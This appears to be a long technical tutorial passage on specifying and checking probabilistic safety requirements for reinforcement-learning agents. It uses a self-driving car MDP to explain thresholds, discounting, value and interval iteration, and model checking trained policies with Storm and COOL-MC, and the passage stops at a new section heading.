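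For the same reason, a car that has gone a long time without charging has not yet violated the requirement to recharge again and again. Adding a deadline turns this requirement into a safety property. If the car must charge at least once every 50 steps, it violates the requirement as soon as it goes 50 steps without charging.

A car that never leaves its parking space satisfies P≥1[G ¬collision]. Requiring the car to arrive eventually would rule this out, but the safety fragment cannot express that requirement. For a learning agent, the reward can provide the reason to drive instead. Goodall and Belardinelli (2026) take this approach in *RECREG*, where they look for the policy with the highest expected reward among those that satisfy a safety property with at least a given probability.

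"No collision until the goal is reached" combines a safety requirement with a liveness requirement. A collision on the way violates it within finitely many steps, but no finite part of a run can show that the car will never arrive. Katoen and colleagues prove that every property is the conjunction of a safety property and a liveness property, and they give an algorithm that separates the two for formulas without nested P or strict bounds. Here the safety part is P≥0.9[¬collision W arrived], which replaces U with W. The liveness part is that this formula implies the original one. The owner can put the safety part in the specification and leave arrival to the reward. In the car model, the safety part has the same probability as G ¬collision, because nothing happens after arrival. In a model where the car drives on, it would allow collisions after the first arrival, which may not be what the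 owner wants.

### Requirements about the past

Suppose a distance warning sounds before the car comes near another vehicle, so each visit to the state near counts as an ignored warning. The owner will forgive only one ignored warning per trip. The first and second visits lead to the same state, but only the second violates the rule, so no label on the four states can mark the violation.

Goodall and Belardinelli add the missing memory to the state with a finite automaton, a simple machine that reads the labels of a path one step at a time. For this rule, the automaton has three states, 0, 1 and 2, which count the warnings ignored so far. It starts in 0, moves up one state at each visit to near, and stays in 2 once it gets there. It is in 2 exactly when the part of the path it has read so far is a witness of a violation.

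The *product* of the MDP and the automaton has a state for each pair, such as (far, 1). The MDP state changes with the same probabilities as before, and the automaton state changes according to the label of the new MDP state. If the car chooses "fast" in (far, 1), it moves to (near, 2) with probability 0.4 and to (arrived, 1) with probability 0.6. The car can reach ten of the twelve pairs. Every pair with automaton state 2 gets the label *bad*. The rule about the past is now AG ¬bad, or P≥δ[G ¬bad] with a threshold. Goodall and Belardinelli show that the probability of keeping the original rule is 1 minus the probability of reaching a bad state in the product.

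Under slow+brake, the car comes near with probability 0.2, brakes successfully with probability 0.95 and comes near again with probability 0.2, so the probability of reaching bad is 0.2 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.038. Under fast+brake, it is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.152. A car that keeps its speed when near never reaches bad, because its trip ends at the first approach, perhaps in a collision. The rule about warnings therefore has to be used together with the rule about collisions, as in P≥0.9[G ¬bad] ∧ P≥0.97[G ¬collision].

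Slow+brake is the only one of the four policies that satisfies both parts. Another policy that satisfies them is to always brake, drive fast until the first approach and drive slowly afterwards. Its probability of reaching bad is 0.4 × 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.076, and its collision probability is 0.0247. This policy needs memory in the original MDP because it chooses different actions on different visits to far, but it needs no memory in the product, where (far, 0) and (far, 1) are different states. Goodall and Belardinelli warn that an agent without this extra information may miss the required probability or earn less reward than it could.

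The same construction covers the deadlines in the table. For an answer within three steps, the automaton tracks how long the oldest open request has been waiting. It needs five states: no open request, waiting for 0, 1 or 2 steps, and too late. An automaton that records whether the previous state was near also handles the LTL formula G(near → X far). The construction makes the model larger, with up to five times as many states for the three-step deadline.

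A finite automaton can detect violations of any safety property expressible in linear temporal logic, but not of every safety property. One exception is the rule that a car must never have accelerated more often than it has braked. This is a safety property because every violation has a finite witness, the part of the run that ends when accelerations first outnumber brakings. But to detect this, the automaton would have to store how many more times the car has braked than accelerated, and this number has no upper limit over an infinite horizon.

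## How a threshold bounds the permitted risk

The formula in a safety objective determines which runs count as violations, and the threshold δ limits their probability. If a policy satisfies ⟨AG ¬collision, δ⟩, read as P≥δ[G ¬collision], then a run from the stated start contains a collision with probability at most 1 − δ. This limit is the *permitted risk*. With δ = 0.95, the permitted risk is 0.05, or one trip in 20, and only fast+keep exceeds it from far. With δ = 0.98, it is 0.02, and only slow+brake, with a collision probability of 0.0123, meets this limit.

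The threshold limits the probability of a collision on each trip, not the number of collisions in a set of trips. A car with a collision probability of exactly 0.05 has an average of five collisions in 100 trips, but it has more than five about 38 per cent of the time. Having more than five collisions in 100 trips therefore does not prove that the car violates the objective.

The meaning of δ varies between papers. *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) uses it for the permitted risk, so a δ of 0.05 there is a threshold of 0.95 here. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* uses it as a setting for comparing the risk of an action with that of the safest action available.

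### Small risks over many steps

Suppose a vehicle has a 0.001 probability of colliding at each step. Over 10 steps its collision probability is about 1 per cent, over 100 steps 9.5 per cent, and over 1,000 steps 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or 63 per cent. To satisfy a threshold of 0.95 over 1,000 steps, the vehicle would need a risk per step of at most about 0.00005.

Like the patrolling warehouse vehicle, this vehicle fails with probability 1 over an infinite horizon, so it violates the objective for every δ above 0. The car in the running example avoids this only because its trips end.

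*Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, an overview article, warns that an infinite horizon can make a probabilistic requirement almost as strict as absolute safety. It recommends a finite horizon, such as the duration of the mission, the expected battery life or the time a safety procedure takes. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* gives another reason to keep the horizon finite, since errors in the model accumulate as it grows.

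A horizon can also be too short. The experiments in that paper look 10 steps ahead, which in the arcade game *Pac-Man* is not enough to keep three or four ghosts from encircling the player before the game is won.

A limit on risk over a short window can allow a much higher risk over a long run. *Approximate Shielding of Atari Agents for Safe Exploration* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) defines ε-bounded safety, which requires the agent to stay safe for the next n steps from a given state with probability at least 1 − ε. The vehicle with a risk of 0.001 per step meets this requirement with ε = 0.01 and n = 10 in every state before a collision, but it has a 63 per cent chance of colliding within 1,000 steps. If the guarantee holds at the start of each of k successive n-step windows, the probability of staying safe through all of them may be as low as (1 − ε)ᵏ.

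### Per trip or per lifetime

The collision limit of 0.5 per cent in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* has no unit. If it applies to each trip, it allows an expected five collisions in 1,000 trips. If the trips are also independent, a car at the limit has a 0.993 probability of at least one collision in those trips. Someone who drives to work and back on 250 days a year makes 500 trips, and at that rate could expect 2.5 collisions a year.

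If the same 0.5 per cent applies to the car's whole life, and the car makes 10,000 trips, the permitted risk per trip is about one in two million. The per-trip and whole-life readings differ by a factor of 10,000, far more than any two thresholds an owner would normally argue about.

### The same policy from different states

Fast+brake satisfies a threshold of 0.95 from far but not from near, because trips that never come near another vehicle lower the average risk from far. Once the car is near another vehicle, a passenger faces a risk of 0.0806, although the policy satisfies the objective from the start of the trip.

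Pranger and colleagues classify each state by whether the policy satisfies the objective from there. For fast+brake and a threshold of 0.95, far and arrived are safe states, and near and collision are failure states. A failure state here is one where the risk is too high, whether or not a collision has occurred.

Some models have a probability distribution over starting states. Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025) point out in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* that this distribution can be replaced with a single new starting state that leads to the others with the same probabilities. The objective then limits the average risk over all starts. If a tenth of the trips begin in near because the car pulls out into traffic, fast+brake has an average risk of 0.0371 and satisfies the threshold of 0.95. It would still satisfy the threshold until about 37 per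 cent of the trips began in near. An owner who wants the limit to hold for each start has to check each one separately.

### Requiring the limit in every state

An owner might go further and want the limit to hold throughout the trip. The obvious formula is

P≥1[G P≥δ[G ¬collision]].

It is meant to keep the car in states from which it avoids a collision with probability at least δ. Taken literally, however, it rules out every collision, even for δ = 0.01. In the collision state, ¬collision is already false, so G ¬collision has probability 0 there and the inner formula is false for any δ above 0. Every run that reaches the collision state therefore violates the outer G, and the outer threshold of 1 requires such runs to have probability 0.

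Conversely, if the car collides with probability 0, it avoids a collision with probability 1 from every state it can reach, so the inner formula is true in all those states. The whole formula is equivalent to P≥1[G ¬collision], and hence to AG ¬collision, for every positive δ.

Adding "collision or" inside the outer G repairs the formula:

P≥1[G(collision ∨ P≥δ[G ¬collision])].

The collision state now satisfies the condition in brackets, so the inner limit matters only in the other states. With δ = 0.9, both braking policies pass from far, because their risks in near are 0.0617 and 0.0806. The two policies that keep their speed fail, because their risk in near is 0.2. With δ = 0.93 only slow+brake passes, and with δ = 0.95 no policy passes.

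Slow+keep shows how much the two readings can differ. It satisfies a threshold of 0.95 from the start of the trip because it seldom comes near another vehicle. But it fails the repaired formula even at 0.9, because one approach in five ends in a collision.

The repaired formula also limits the risk of the whole trip to 1 − δ, because it covers the starting state. This limit holds because the inner formula has an infinite horizon and its probability depends on what the policy actually does later. A limit on single actions that assumes the safest choices afterwards gives no such bound, since the agent may take the permitted risk again at every step.

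### Limits on expected cost

Most research on safe reinforcement learning instead limits the expected total cost that the agent incurs for unsafe behaviour. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) lists 22 representative papers that limit expected cumulative cost and only four that limit the probability of ever visiting an unsafe state. Costs add up over the steps of a run just as rewards do, so algorithms designed for rewards can handle them too. According to Wachi and colleagues, problems that limit the probability are hard to solve directly, and most work on them relies on approximations or extra assumptions.

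If each collision costs 1 and nothing else costs anything, the expected cost is the expected number of collisions. This is at least the probability of a collision, because every run with a collision adds at least 1. Limiting the expected number to 0.05 therefore guarantees that the probability of no collision meets a threshold of 0.95.

Wachi and colleagues prove this for visits to unsafe states by adding up the probabilities of being in an unsafe state at each step. Visits differ from collisions in the running example because the car stays in the collision state forever, so one crash would count as a new visit at every later step. To count crashes, the cost must apply only when the car enters that state.

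The limit on the expected number of collisions is stricter than necessary when collisions come in clusters. If 1 per cent of runs contain ten collisions each and the rest contain none, the expected number is 0.1, although the probability of a collision is only 0.01. A limit of 1 or more gives no guarantee about the probability, because a car that crashes exactly once on every trip satisfies it.

Discounting removes the guarantee even when the limit is small. Learning algorithms usually multiply a reward or cost at step t by γᵗ, where the *discount factor* γ is slightly below 1, so that later events count for less. With γ = 0.99, a crash at step 300 counts as 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 0.049. A policy that is certain to crash at step 300 therefore satisfies a limit of 0.05 on the discounted cost.

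| Behaviour | Probability of a collision | Expected collisions | Expected discounted collisions, γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One collision at step 10 in 4% of runs | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.036 |
| Ten collisions, at steps 10 to 19, in 1% of runs | 0.01 | 0.1 | 0.086 |
| One collision at step 300 in every run | 1 | 1 | 0.049 |

With a limit of 0.05 in each column, the constraint on discounted cost permits the third behaviour, which is by far the worst, and rules out the second, which has the lowest probability of a collision.

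Mestres and colleagues calculate how much discounting loosens the guarantee over a fixed number of steps. They divide the permitted risk equally among the steps and require the discounted cost of unsafe states to stay within the discounted sum of these allowances. The guaranteed bound equals the permitted risk without discounting, but discounting multiplies it by the average of γ⁻ᵏ over all steps k. For steps 0 to 300 and a permitted risk of 0.05, the bound rises to 0.058 with γ = 0.999 and to 0.32 with γ = 0.99. Dividing the allowances by that average restores the original guarantee but makes the requirement more conservative.

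They nevertheless trained their robots, a humanoid and a small drone, with a discounted and smoothed cost. Using the probability constraint directly tended to stall learning. They suspect this is because its signal is sparse, showing only whether the whole run was safe.

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues instead discount the reward but not the risk. They look for the policy with the highest discounted reward among those whose probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most p. The drawback is that the best such policy may need memory. A similar case arises in the running example when the goal is the shortest average trip instead of the highest discounted reward. If the permitted risk is 0.03, slow+brake is the only one of the four memoryless policies that qualifies, and its trips average 2.72 steps. The policy with memory that always brakes and drives fast only until its first approach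 also qualifies, and its trips average 2.43 steps.

### Several requirements at once

Suppose the owner requires a probability of at least 0.99 of avoiding a collision and a probability of at least 0.99 of staying on the road. The probability of satisfying both requirements in the same run may be as low as 0.98. This follows from Boole's inequality, which Wachi and colleagues also use in their proof: the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities. If each requirement is satisfied with probability exactly 0.99, the joint probability is 0.98 when no run contains both violations, 0.9801 when the violations are independent, and 0.99 when they always occur together. With ten such requirements, the guaranteed probability of satisfying all of them in the same run is only 0.9.

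The owner can guarantee that both requirements hold together with probability at least 0.99 by demanding 0.995 for each. This may be stricter than necessary, because some runs can violate both requirements, and adding the two risks counts those runs twice. For example, under slow+brake, the car ignores a second warning with probability 0.038 and collides with probability 0.0123. These add up to 0.0503, which is too high to establish that the policy satisfies both requirements with probability at least 0.95. But the probability of violating at least one is 0.2 × (0.05 + 0.95 × 0.2) = 0.048, so the policy does satisfy the joint limit P≥0.95[G(¬bad ∧ ¬collision)].

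A joint limit is therefore more accurate, but it does not control how the policy divides the permitted risk between the two violations, so a policy could use all of it on collisions. If one violation is much worse than the other, the owner also needs a separate limit on the worse one.

### Severity, repetition and who bears the risk

The label "collision" covers both a scraped bumper and a fatal crash, so a single threshold does not distinguish between them. Separate labels allow a different threshold for each, as in P≥0.95[G ¬scrape] ∧ P≥0.9999[G ¬injury], if the model is detailed enough to show which has occurred.

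Repeated collisions also count only once. In a model where the car drives on after a crash, the first collision already violates G ¬collision, so nothing in the objective discourages the car from having more. An expected-cost limit counts every collision, but many harmless runs can offset a few disastrous ones. *Safe and Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a third kind of limit, on the probability that the total cost of a run exceeds a given amount. If a scrape costs 1 and an injury 100, the owner could require that the total reaches 100 in at most one run in 10,000. One hundred scrapes in a run would then count as much as one injury, so the owner still has to decide how the two compare.

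The threshold also doesn't determine how the risk is distributed among trips or people. The car could toss a weighted coin before each trip, using fast+keep with probability 0.55 and slow+brake otherwise. Its collision probability before the toss would be 0.55 × 0.08 + 0.45 × 0.0123 ≈ 0.0496, which satisfies the threshold of 0.95, but more than half of the passengers would travel under fast+keep, which fails it. Requiring the car to meet the threshold whichever way the coin lands would rule this out. Even then, a collision that hurts a passenger and one that hurts a pedestrian would count the same unless they have different labels.

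### Choosing the threshold

The literature gives better reasons for accepting some risk than for choosing any particular threshold. Pranger and colleagues describe δ as user-defined and do not, in the main text, justify the values they use. In their Atari paper, Goodall and Belardinelli value a probability threshold because it lets the user trade safety against progress. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* argues that eliminating risk may be infeasible, because a drone may be unable to rule out a collision with aircraft that behave very irregularly, and because sensors and actuators occasionally fail. When no action satisfies the safety requirement, it advises lowering the requirement if possible.

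The trade-off is easy to see in the running example, where the table lists the quickest of the four policies that each threshold allows.

| Threshold from far | Quickest permitted policy | Collision probability | Average steps per trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.92 | fast+keep | 0.08 | 1.4 |
| 0.95 | slow+keep | 0.04 | 2.2 |
| 0.965 | fast+brake | 0.0323 | 2.26 |
| 0.98 | slow+brake | 0.0123 | 2.72 |

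Raising the threshold from 0.95 to 0.965 adds almost no travel time and prevents about a fifth of the collisions. An owner who chose 0.95 because it is a round number would miss this. It is therefore worth calculating the risk and travel time for several thresholds before choosing one, though the calculation cannot determine how much extra travel time is acceptable to prevent a collision.

The owner can also derive the threshold from an acceptable accident rate. One collision in 1,000 trips corresponds to a threshold of 0.999. No policy in this model satisfies it, so the car would need better brakes, not further training. With slow+brake and a brake failure probability of b, the collision probability is 0.2b/(0.8 + 0.2b). To keep this at or below 0.001, the brakes must fail on at most one approach in 250, instead of one in 20.

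## Computing the probability of staying safe

The car model has only four policies without memory or chance, so comparing their collision probabilities is enough to find the safest. A model with 20 states and two actions in each has 2²⁰ such policies, more than a million. Model checkers therefore work through the states instead of the policies.

### One pass per step

Write vₙ(s) for the highest probability, over all policies, of avoiding a collision for n steps from state s. With no steps left, v₀ is 0 in collision and 1 everywhere else. Each further step uses the values for the step before:

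vₙ₊₁(s) = max over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) × vₙ(s′)

Here P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, and the sum runs over all next states s′. For each action, the rule takes the same weighted average as the equations for a single policy, and keeps the highest. Collision always keeps the value 0. The method is called *value iteration*, and one update of all states is a *pass*. Replacing the maximum with a minimum gives the probability of staying safe under the most dangerous policy.

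In the car model, arrived always has the value 1, so the rule becomes

vₙ₊₁(far) = max(0.5 × vₙ(far) + 0.1 × vₙ(near) + 0.4, 0.4 × vₙ(near) + 0.6)

vₙ₊₁(near) = max(0.95 × vₙ(far), 0.8)

The first line compares "slow" with "fast", and the second compares "brake" with "keep".

| Passes | far | near |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.95 |
| 2 | 0.995 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.9925 | 0.94525 |
| 4 | 0.9908 | 0.9429 |
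| 5 | 0.9897 | 0.9412 |
| limit | 0.9877 | 0.9383 |

On the second pass, "slow" gives 0.5 + 0.095 + 0.4 = 0.995 in the far state, and "fast" gives 0.98. "Slow" and "brake" also give the highest probability of staying safe on every later pass, so slow+brake is the safest policy.

Each row is the exact answer for a horizon of that many steps. Checking a requirement such as P≥0.99[G≤30 ¬unsafe] takes 30 passes, and the state needs no step counter because each pass accounts for one step. For a fixed policy, there is no maximum to take, and each pass multiplies a matrix by a vector, as Pranger notes. Over a finite horizon, the safest action may depend on how many steps are left, since a danger that can't be reached in those steps doesn't affect the result.

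### The infinite horizon

The values never rise from one pass to the next, because avoiding a collision for longer is never easier. In a finite model, they approach the highest probability of never colliding. This limit is a *fixed point*, meaning another pass leaves it unchanged.

The limit may not be the only fixed point, because the averaging rule alone does not determine the value of arrived. Halving all the limit values, so that arrived has 0.5, far 0.4938 and near 0.4691, gives another fixed point, and so does setting every value to 0. The probability of staying safe is the greatest fixed point. Value iteration finds it because the starting values are at least as high as those of every fixed point, and each pass preserves this order, since higher values in the next states never lower the averages. Many papers compute the probability of a collision instead, in which case value iteration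 starts from 0 and the values rise towards the least fixed point.

There are also exact methods. For a fixed policy, one can solve the linear equations directly. For an MDP, a *linear program* can replace the maximum with one inequality per action. Pranger gives the program for the highest collision probability. For the car's highest probability of staying safe, the program is to minimise v(far) + v(near) subject to

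v(far) ≥ 0.5 × v(far) + 0.1 × v(near) + 0.4

v(far) ≥ 0.4 × v(near) + 0.6

v(near) ≥ 0.95 × v(far)

v(near) ≥ 0.8

The solution is again 0.9877 and 0.9383. At this solution, the inequalities for "slow" and "brake" hold with equality, so these are the safest actions. Similar programs can also maximise reward.

*Policy iteration* starts with any policy, solves its equations and switches to better actions, repeating until no switch helps. Suppose it starts from fast+keep, which has values of 0.92 in far and 0.8 in near. "Slow" would give 0.94 in far and "brake" would give 0.874 in near, so it switches both actions. No further switch improves slow+brake.

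Linear programming can solve the problem in polynomial time, while value iteration and policy iteration generally need exponential time in the worst case. Hartmanns, Junges and colleagues (2026) report in *The revised practitioner's guide to MDP model checking algorithms* that most participants in tool competitions nevertheless use some form of value iteration. They compared all three methods on three sets of benchmarks and found value iteration a sensible default, although the others were preferable in some settings.

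### Stopping early overstates safety

Value iteration approaches the infinite-horizon value from above, so stopping early gives a result that is too high. After two passes, the value of far is 0.995, which appears to meet a threshold of 0.99 even though no policy in this model meets it. The value first falls below 0.99 on the fifth pass.

Value iteration usually stops when no value changes by more than a tolerance ε. With ε = 0.001, it stops after seven passes on the car model and gives 0.9395 for near. The true value is 0.9383, so the error is larger than ε. This can happen because the test measures only the last change, and many small changes may still follow.

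The error hardly matters in this case, but Haddad and Monmege (2014), in *Reachability in MDPs*, constructed a chain where it does. The chain has 21 states in a row, and a run starts in the middle. To reach a given end, the run needs ten successive steps that each have probability 0.5, and a failed step returns it to the middle. The two ends are equally likely, so each has probability 0.5. PRISM gave 0.000977 for one end with a tolerance of 0.001, and 0.198 with the tolerance set relative to the size of the values. It reported convergence both times. If that end were a collision, an engineer would have read the first result as a 0.999 probability of staying safe.

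Errors of this size seem to be rare in practice. Baier, Klein and colleagues (2017), in *Ensuring the Reliability of Your Model Checker*, ran PRISM on 294 combinations of models and properties with a tolerance of 10⁻⁶. The error exceeded 10⁻⁶ in 67 of them, but exceeded 0.001 in only two and never reached 0.01. However, they also found a model of an error handler, not designed to make value iteration fail, for which it gave a probability of 0.329 instead of 0.687. Without a guarantee on the error, a user can't tell whether their own model has the same problem.

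### Bounds from both sides

The solution is to run a second sequence from below, starting with 0 in far and near and keeping arrived at 1. After n passes, its value is the highest probability of having arrived within n steps, which cannot exceed the probability of never colliding. The true value therefore lies between the two sequences. Haddad and Monmege call this *interval iteration* and credit Brázdil and colleagues with a similar idea developed in parallel. *Correct Approximation of Stationary Distributions* (2023) recounts that until then, model checkers had no stopping test with a guarantee, even for the probability of reaching a state.

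| Passes | Lower bound for far | Upper bound for far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.6 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.92 | 0.995 |
| 5 | 0.968 | 0.9897 |
| 8 | 0.9823 | 0.9882 |
| 13 | 0.9871 | 0.9877 |

After 13 passes, the bounds differ by less than 0.001 in both far and near, but checking a threshold may take fewer. The upper bound shows after five passes that no policy meets a threshold of 0.99, and the lower bound shows after eight that some policy meets 0.98.

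On the chain with 21 states, interval iteration took 10,548 steps and placed the probability between 0.4995 and 0.5005. *Sound Value Iteration* (Quatmann and Katoen, 2018) reports similarly slow convergence on a small MDP. With ordinary value iteration, PRISM and Storm both returned 0.7248 instead of the correct 0.75. Interval iteration gave a correct result but needed roughly 300,000 iterations.

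Their own method makes better use of each pass. Under slow+brake, the probability that a car starting in far has collided within five steps is 0.0103, and the probability that it is still on the road is 0.1066. Interval iteration allows for the possibility that all the cars still on the road will collide, so its upper bound on the risk is 0.1169. But a car still on the road is again in far or near, and its future risk cannot exceed the higher of the two states' risks. Call that higher risk u. From near, the probability of a collision within five steps is 0.0588, and the probability of still being on the road is 0.1565. If near has the higher risk, then

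u ≤ 0.0588 + 0.1565 × u,

so u is at most 0.0697. The same calculation for far gives a smaller number, so 0.0697 is a valid bound whichever state has the higher risk. The risk from far is therefore at most 0.0103 + 0.1066 × 0.0697 = 0.0177. The true risk is 0.0123.

In their experiments, this method was about 20 per cent faster on average. *Value Iteration with Guessing for Markov Chains and Markov Decision Processes* (2025) lists it among the main related methods, together with interval iteration and *optimistic value iteration*, which guesses the missing bound and then checks the guess.

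### States where the agent can stay forever

The two sequences may not meet. Suppose the car has a third action in far, "wait", which keeps it in far with probability 1. A car that waits forever never collides, so the highest probability of staying safe from far is now 1. The upper sequence correctly stays at 1. The lower sequence rises only to 0.9877, however many passes are run, because "wait" just returns the current value of far and so never raises it.

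The state far and the action "wait" form an *end component*, a set of states and actions in which the agent can move between all the states and never has to leave. Haddad and Monmege use the model's graph to find these sets in polynomial time, then simplify the model before the iteration begins, in a way that depends on the question.

Under the safest policy, the probability of avoiding a collision is 1 from every state in a collision-free end component, because the agent can stay in that component forever. The method therefore merges all such states into one safe state.

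This would be wrong for the most dangerous policy, because that policy would leave the end component. The lowest probability of staying safe from far is still 0.92, from fast+keep, but the lower sequence gets stuck at 0 because the value of "wait" at each step is the previous minimum. Here they replace each end component that the agent can leave with a single state and keep only the actions that may lead out of it. In the car model, this removes "wait", and the two sequences meet at 0.92.

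### Checking the answer independently

Even a sound method can give a wrong answer if the program implementing it has an error. Chatterjee, Quatmann and colleagues (2025), in *Fixed Point Certificates for Reachability and Expected Rewards in MDPs*, list four sources of error: ordinary bugs, unsound algorithms or shortcuts, rounding, and faults in external software such as linear-programming solvers. Their model checker produces a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

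For example, suppose the claimed lower bounds in the original car model are 0.9875 for far, 0.938 for near, 1 for arrived and 0 for collision. One pass raises the first two to 0.98755 and 0.938125. If a pass lowers none of the claimed values, none of them exceeds the greatest fixed point, so the safest policy avoids a collision from far with probability at least 0.9875. Checking the bounds takes one pass, however long the original computation took.

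An upper bound on the probability of staying safe needs more evidence. If every state is assigned a safety probability of 0, a pass leaves the values unchanged, but this doesn't show that the car is certain to collide. The certificate must also include step counts showing that a collision remains possible whatever the agent does. Chatterjee and colleagues proved the method correct in the proof assistant Isabelle/HOL and used it to certify reference results for a standard set of benchmarks.

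### The cost of more objects

The survey *Reinforcement Learning* (1996) notes that one pass takes, in the worst case, a number of operations proportional to |A| × |S|², where |A| is the number of actions and |S| the number of states. A pass is faster if each action leads to only a few states. The number of passes can be the larger problem. Adding one state at each end of the 21-state chain roughly doubles that number.

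The problem can be solved in time polynomial in the size of the MDP, according to *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021), but that size grows exponentially with the number of objects in the model. Suppose a more detailed driving model records which of three lanes each surrounding vehicle is in and its distance in ten bands. One vehicle has 30 possible positions, two have 900 combinations, and six have 729 million. Storing one value per state for six vehicles would take nearly 6 gigabytes at the usual eight bytes per number, and adding the car's own speed or an automaton for past events would take more.

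Leaving out features that do not affect safety makes the model smaller, and checking a single policy requires only the states that policy can reach. *Symbolic* methods can also help by storing the model as a decision diagram, which represents repeated structure only once. Kwiatkowska and colleagues explain that this worked well for randomised algorithms and communication protocols because their models are highly regular. It helps much less for a model with 729 million states and little regularity.

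### PRISM, Storm and Tempest

PRISM is both a modelling language and a model checker. Given the car model and the query Pmax=? [G !"collision"], it computes the highest probability of staying safe, 0.9877. One of its four engines stores every state explicitly, and the other three rely partly or wholly on decision diagrams. Baier and colleagues added interval iteration to all four engines in an extension of PRISM.

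Storm answers the same kind of query and also has a Python interface. Quatmann and Katoen implemented their method in Storm, and Chatterjee and colleagues extended the tool to produce certificates. In 2018 both PRISM and Storm still used ordinary value iteration by default, so anyone relying on a result close to the threshold should check which method produced it.

Tempest is built on Storm and designed for shields, the components that block risky actions. For every action in every state, it computes the probability of a violation if the agent takes that action and makes the safest choices afterwards. A shield may have to permit several actions in the same state. PRISM can produce a single best policy, but *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* notes that it has no built-in way to export a set of permitted actions for each state. Tempest's Python library, TempestPy, uses sound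 methods by default. Tempest stores every state explicitly when it computes a shield, which restricts it to small state spaces.

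## Checking a trained agent against the specification

Value iteration finds the highest and lowest probabilities of avoiding a collision that any policy can achieve in a model. An owner who has already trained a car needs the probability for that car's policy. From the state far, 0.95 lies between the highest and lowest probabilities, so whether the car satisfies ⟨AG ¬collision, 0.95⟩ depends on the policy it has learned.

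A trained agent's learned behavior is stored in the weights of a neural network, and nobody can tell from those weights how the agent will drive. But a model checker only needs the network's chosen action in each state, which we can get by feeding the state to the network.

### Building the chain from the network's choices

COOL-MC connects trained policies to the model checker Storm. Suppose the car has learned slow+brake, but the owner doesn't know this yet. COOL-MC starts in far, feeds that state to the network and gets "slow". It looks up the row for "slow" in the model and adds the transitions to far, near and arrived, with probabilities 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. It then moves on to near, gets "brake", and adds the transitions to far and collision. The car has no choices in arrived or collision, so these two queries complete the induced Markov chain. Storm solves it and returns 0.9877.

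The procedure is the same for a large model. It visits each reachable state once, queries the network there, and follows only the transitions of the action the network returns. It does not explore past states where the formula is already decided.

This works only if the network always returns the same action in the same state. Gross limits the method to memoryless, deterministic policies in environments with a PRISM model. He also explains that if the network picks an action that is unavailable in the current state, COOL-MC takes the first available one in alphabetical order. The result therefore applies to the network together with this rule, and deploying the network with a different fallback means running a policy that Storm has not checked.

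### A blood bank's orders

A 2026 *COOL-MC* paper on platelet inventory checks a network that places orders for a regional blood bank in the Netherlands. Platelets keep for only about five days, so large orders lead to waste and small ones to shortages. In training, the agent's penalty for a missing unit was five times the penalty for an expired one.

The state records the weekday, the stock in each of five age groups, the order on its way, and whether the next event is an order or the day's demand. Each day takes two steps. The requirement is

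P≤0.05[F≤200 empty],

which allows a probability of at most 0.05 that the stock runs out within 200 steps, or 100 days. Storm computes 0.029, so the policy passes. The probability of a completely full store, which risks waste, is 0.0105 over the same period.

For the stockout requirement, the chain has 5,209 states and the full MDP has 1,684,220. The full MDP is still small enough for Storm to check, and the lowest stockout probability any policy can achieve is about 3 in 10 billion. The trained policy meets the limit with a risk roughly 90 million times that minimum. It isn't necessarily a bad policy, since the safest one may waste far more platelets, but the verdict "satisfied" doesn't show the gap. The margin also depends on the horizon. If the risk over the next 200 steps is the same, the total over 400 steps is about 0.057, and the policy fails the same limit.

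Once the chain exists, further queries take little extra computation. The query P=?[stock≥5 U≤200 empty] gives the probability that the stock falls from at least five units to zero in a single step. The result is 0.015, compared with an overall stockout probability of 0.029, so about half of all stockouts occur without a period of low stock in which a human could intervene. One can also change the policy and check it again. Replacing every order of 14 units with an order of 6, which affects 11.8 per cent of the reachable states, changes the stockout probability only from 0.029 to 0.0287. Removing the network's input for the freshest platelets raises it more than elevenfold, to about one in three.

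### Policies that a language model writes

The same check works when Gross has a language model write a network's weights instead of training the network. Given the PRISM code and the requirement, the language model chooses a policy and outputs a number for every weight.

This is possible because small networks can express rules exactly. Their neurons compute relu(z), which is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. For a whole-number fuel level f, the difference relu(f − 3) − relu(f − 4) is 1 if f is at least 4 and 0 otherwise, so two neurons can test whether a taxi has enough fuel. A neuron in the next layer can combine several such tests into a rule.

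The language model first writes a complete network. It then receives the states where the network doesn't choose the optimal action, and edits the weights. Finally, Storm computes the probability of satisfying the requirement. If this is too low, the language model receives the result, a sample of the network's decisions and one simulated run, and tries again. It has to infer which decisions caused the failure.

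Gross tested two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, on a slippery grid, a taxi and a simple stock market. In all 18 runs, the first network reached the highest probability possible in the environment model. The problems are small, with at most 14,551 states, and the language models may have seen the public PRISM code before.

The taxi experiments are more informative, because some of the networks failed. The taxi must complete two jobs and must never carry a passenger with less than 4 units of fuel before it has finished:

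P≥1[¬(passenger ∧ fuel<4) U jobs_done=2].

All six runs for this requirement ended with a network that satisfies it. In one run, the first network already satisfied it, although it chose an optimal action in only 37.9 per cent of the states. The second step raised that share to 98.4 per cent, but the probability of satisfying the requirement fell from 1 to 0. It returned to 1 after one round of feedback from Storm.

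The two figures can move in opposite directions, and a developer who had checked only the percentage would have kept the broken network. The percentage counts every state equally, but mistakes in states the taxi never reaches don't affect the requirement, and a single mistake in a state that every run passes through can make the taxi fail it.

Gross also took the six taxi networks that the language models had written for two jobs, without the fuel rule, and checked them in a model with three jobs. Four completed the third job with probability 1 and two with probability 0. All six had perfect results in the two-job check, but it ended with the second job, so it did not cover what the taxi does afterwards.

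### Querying the policy where its choice matters most

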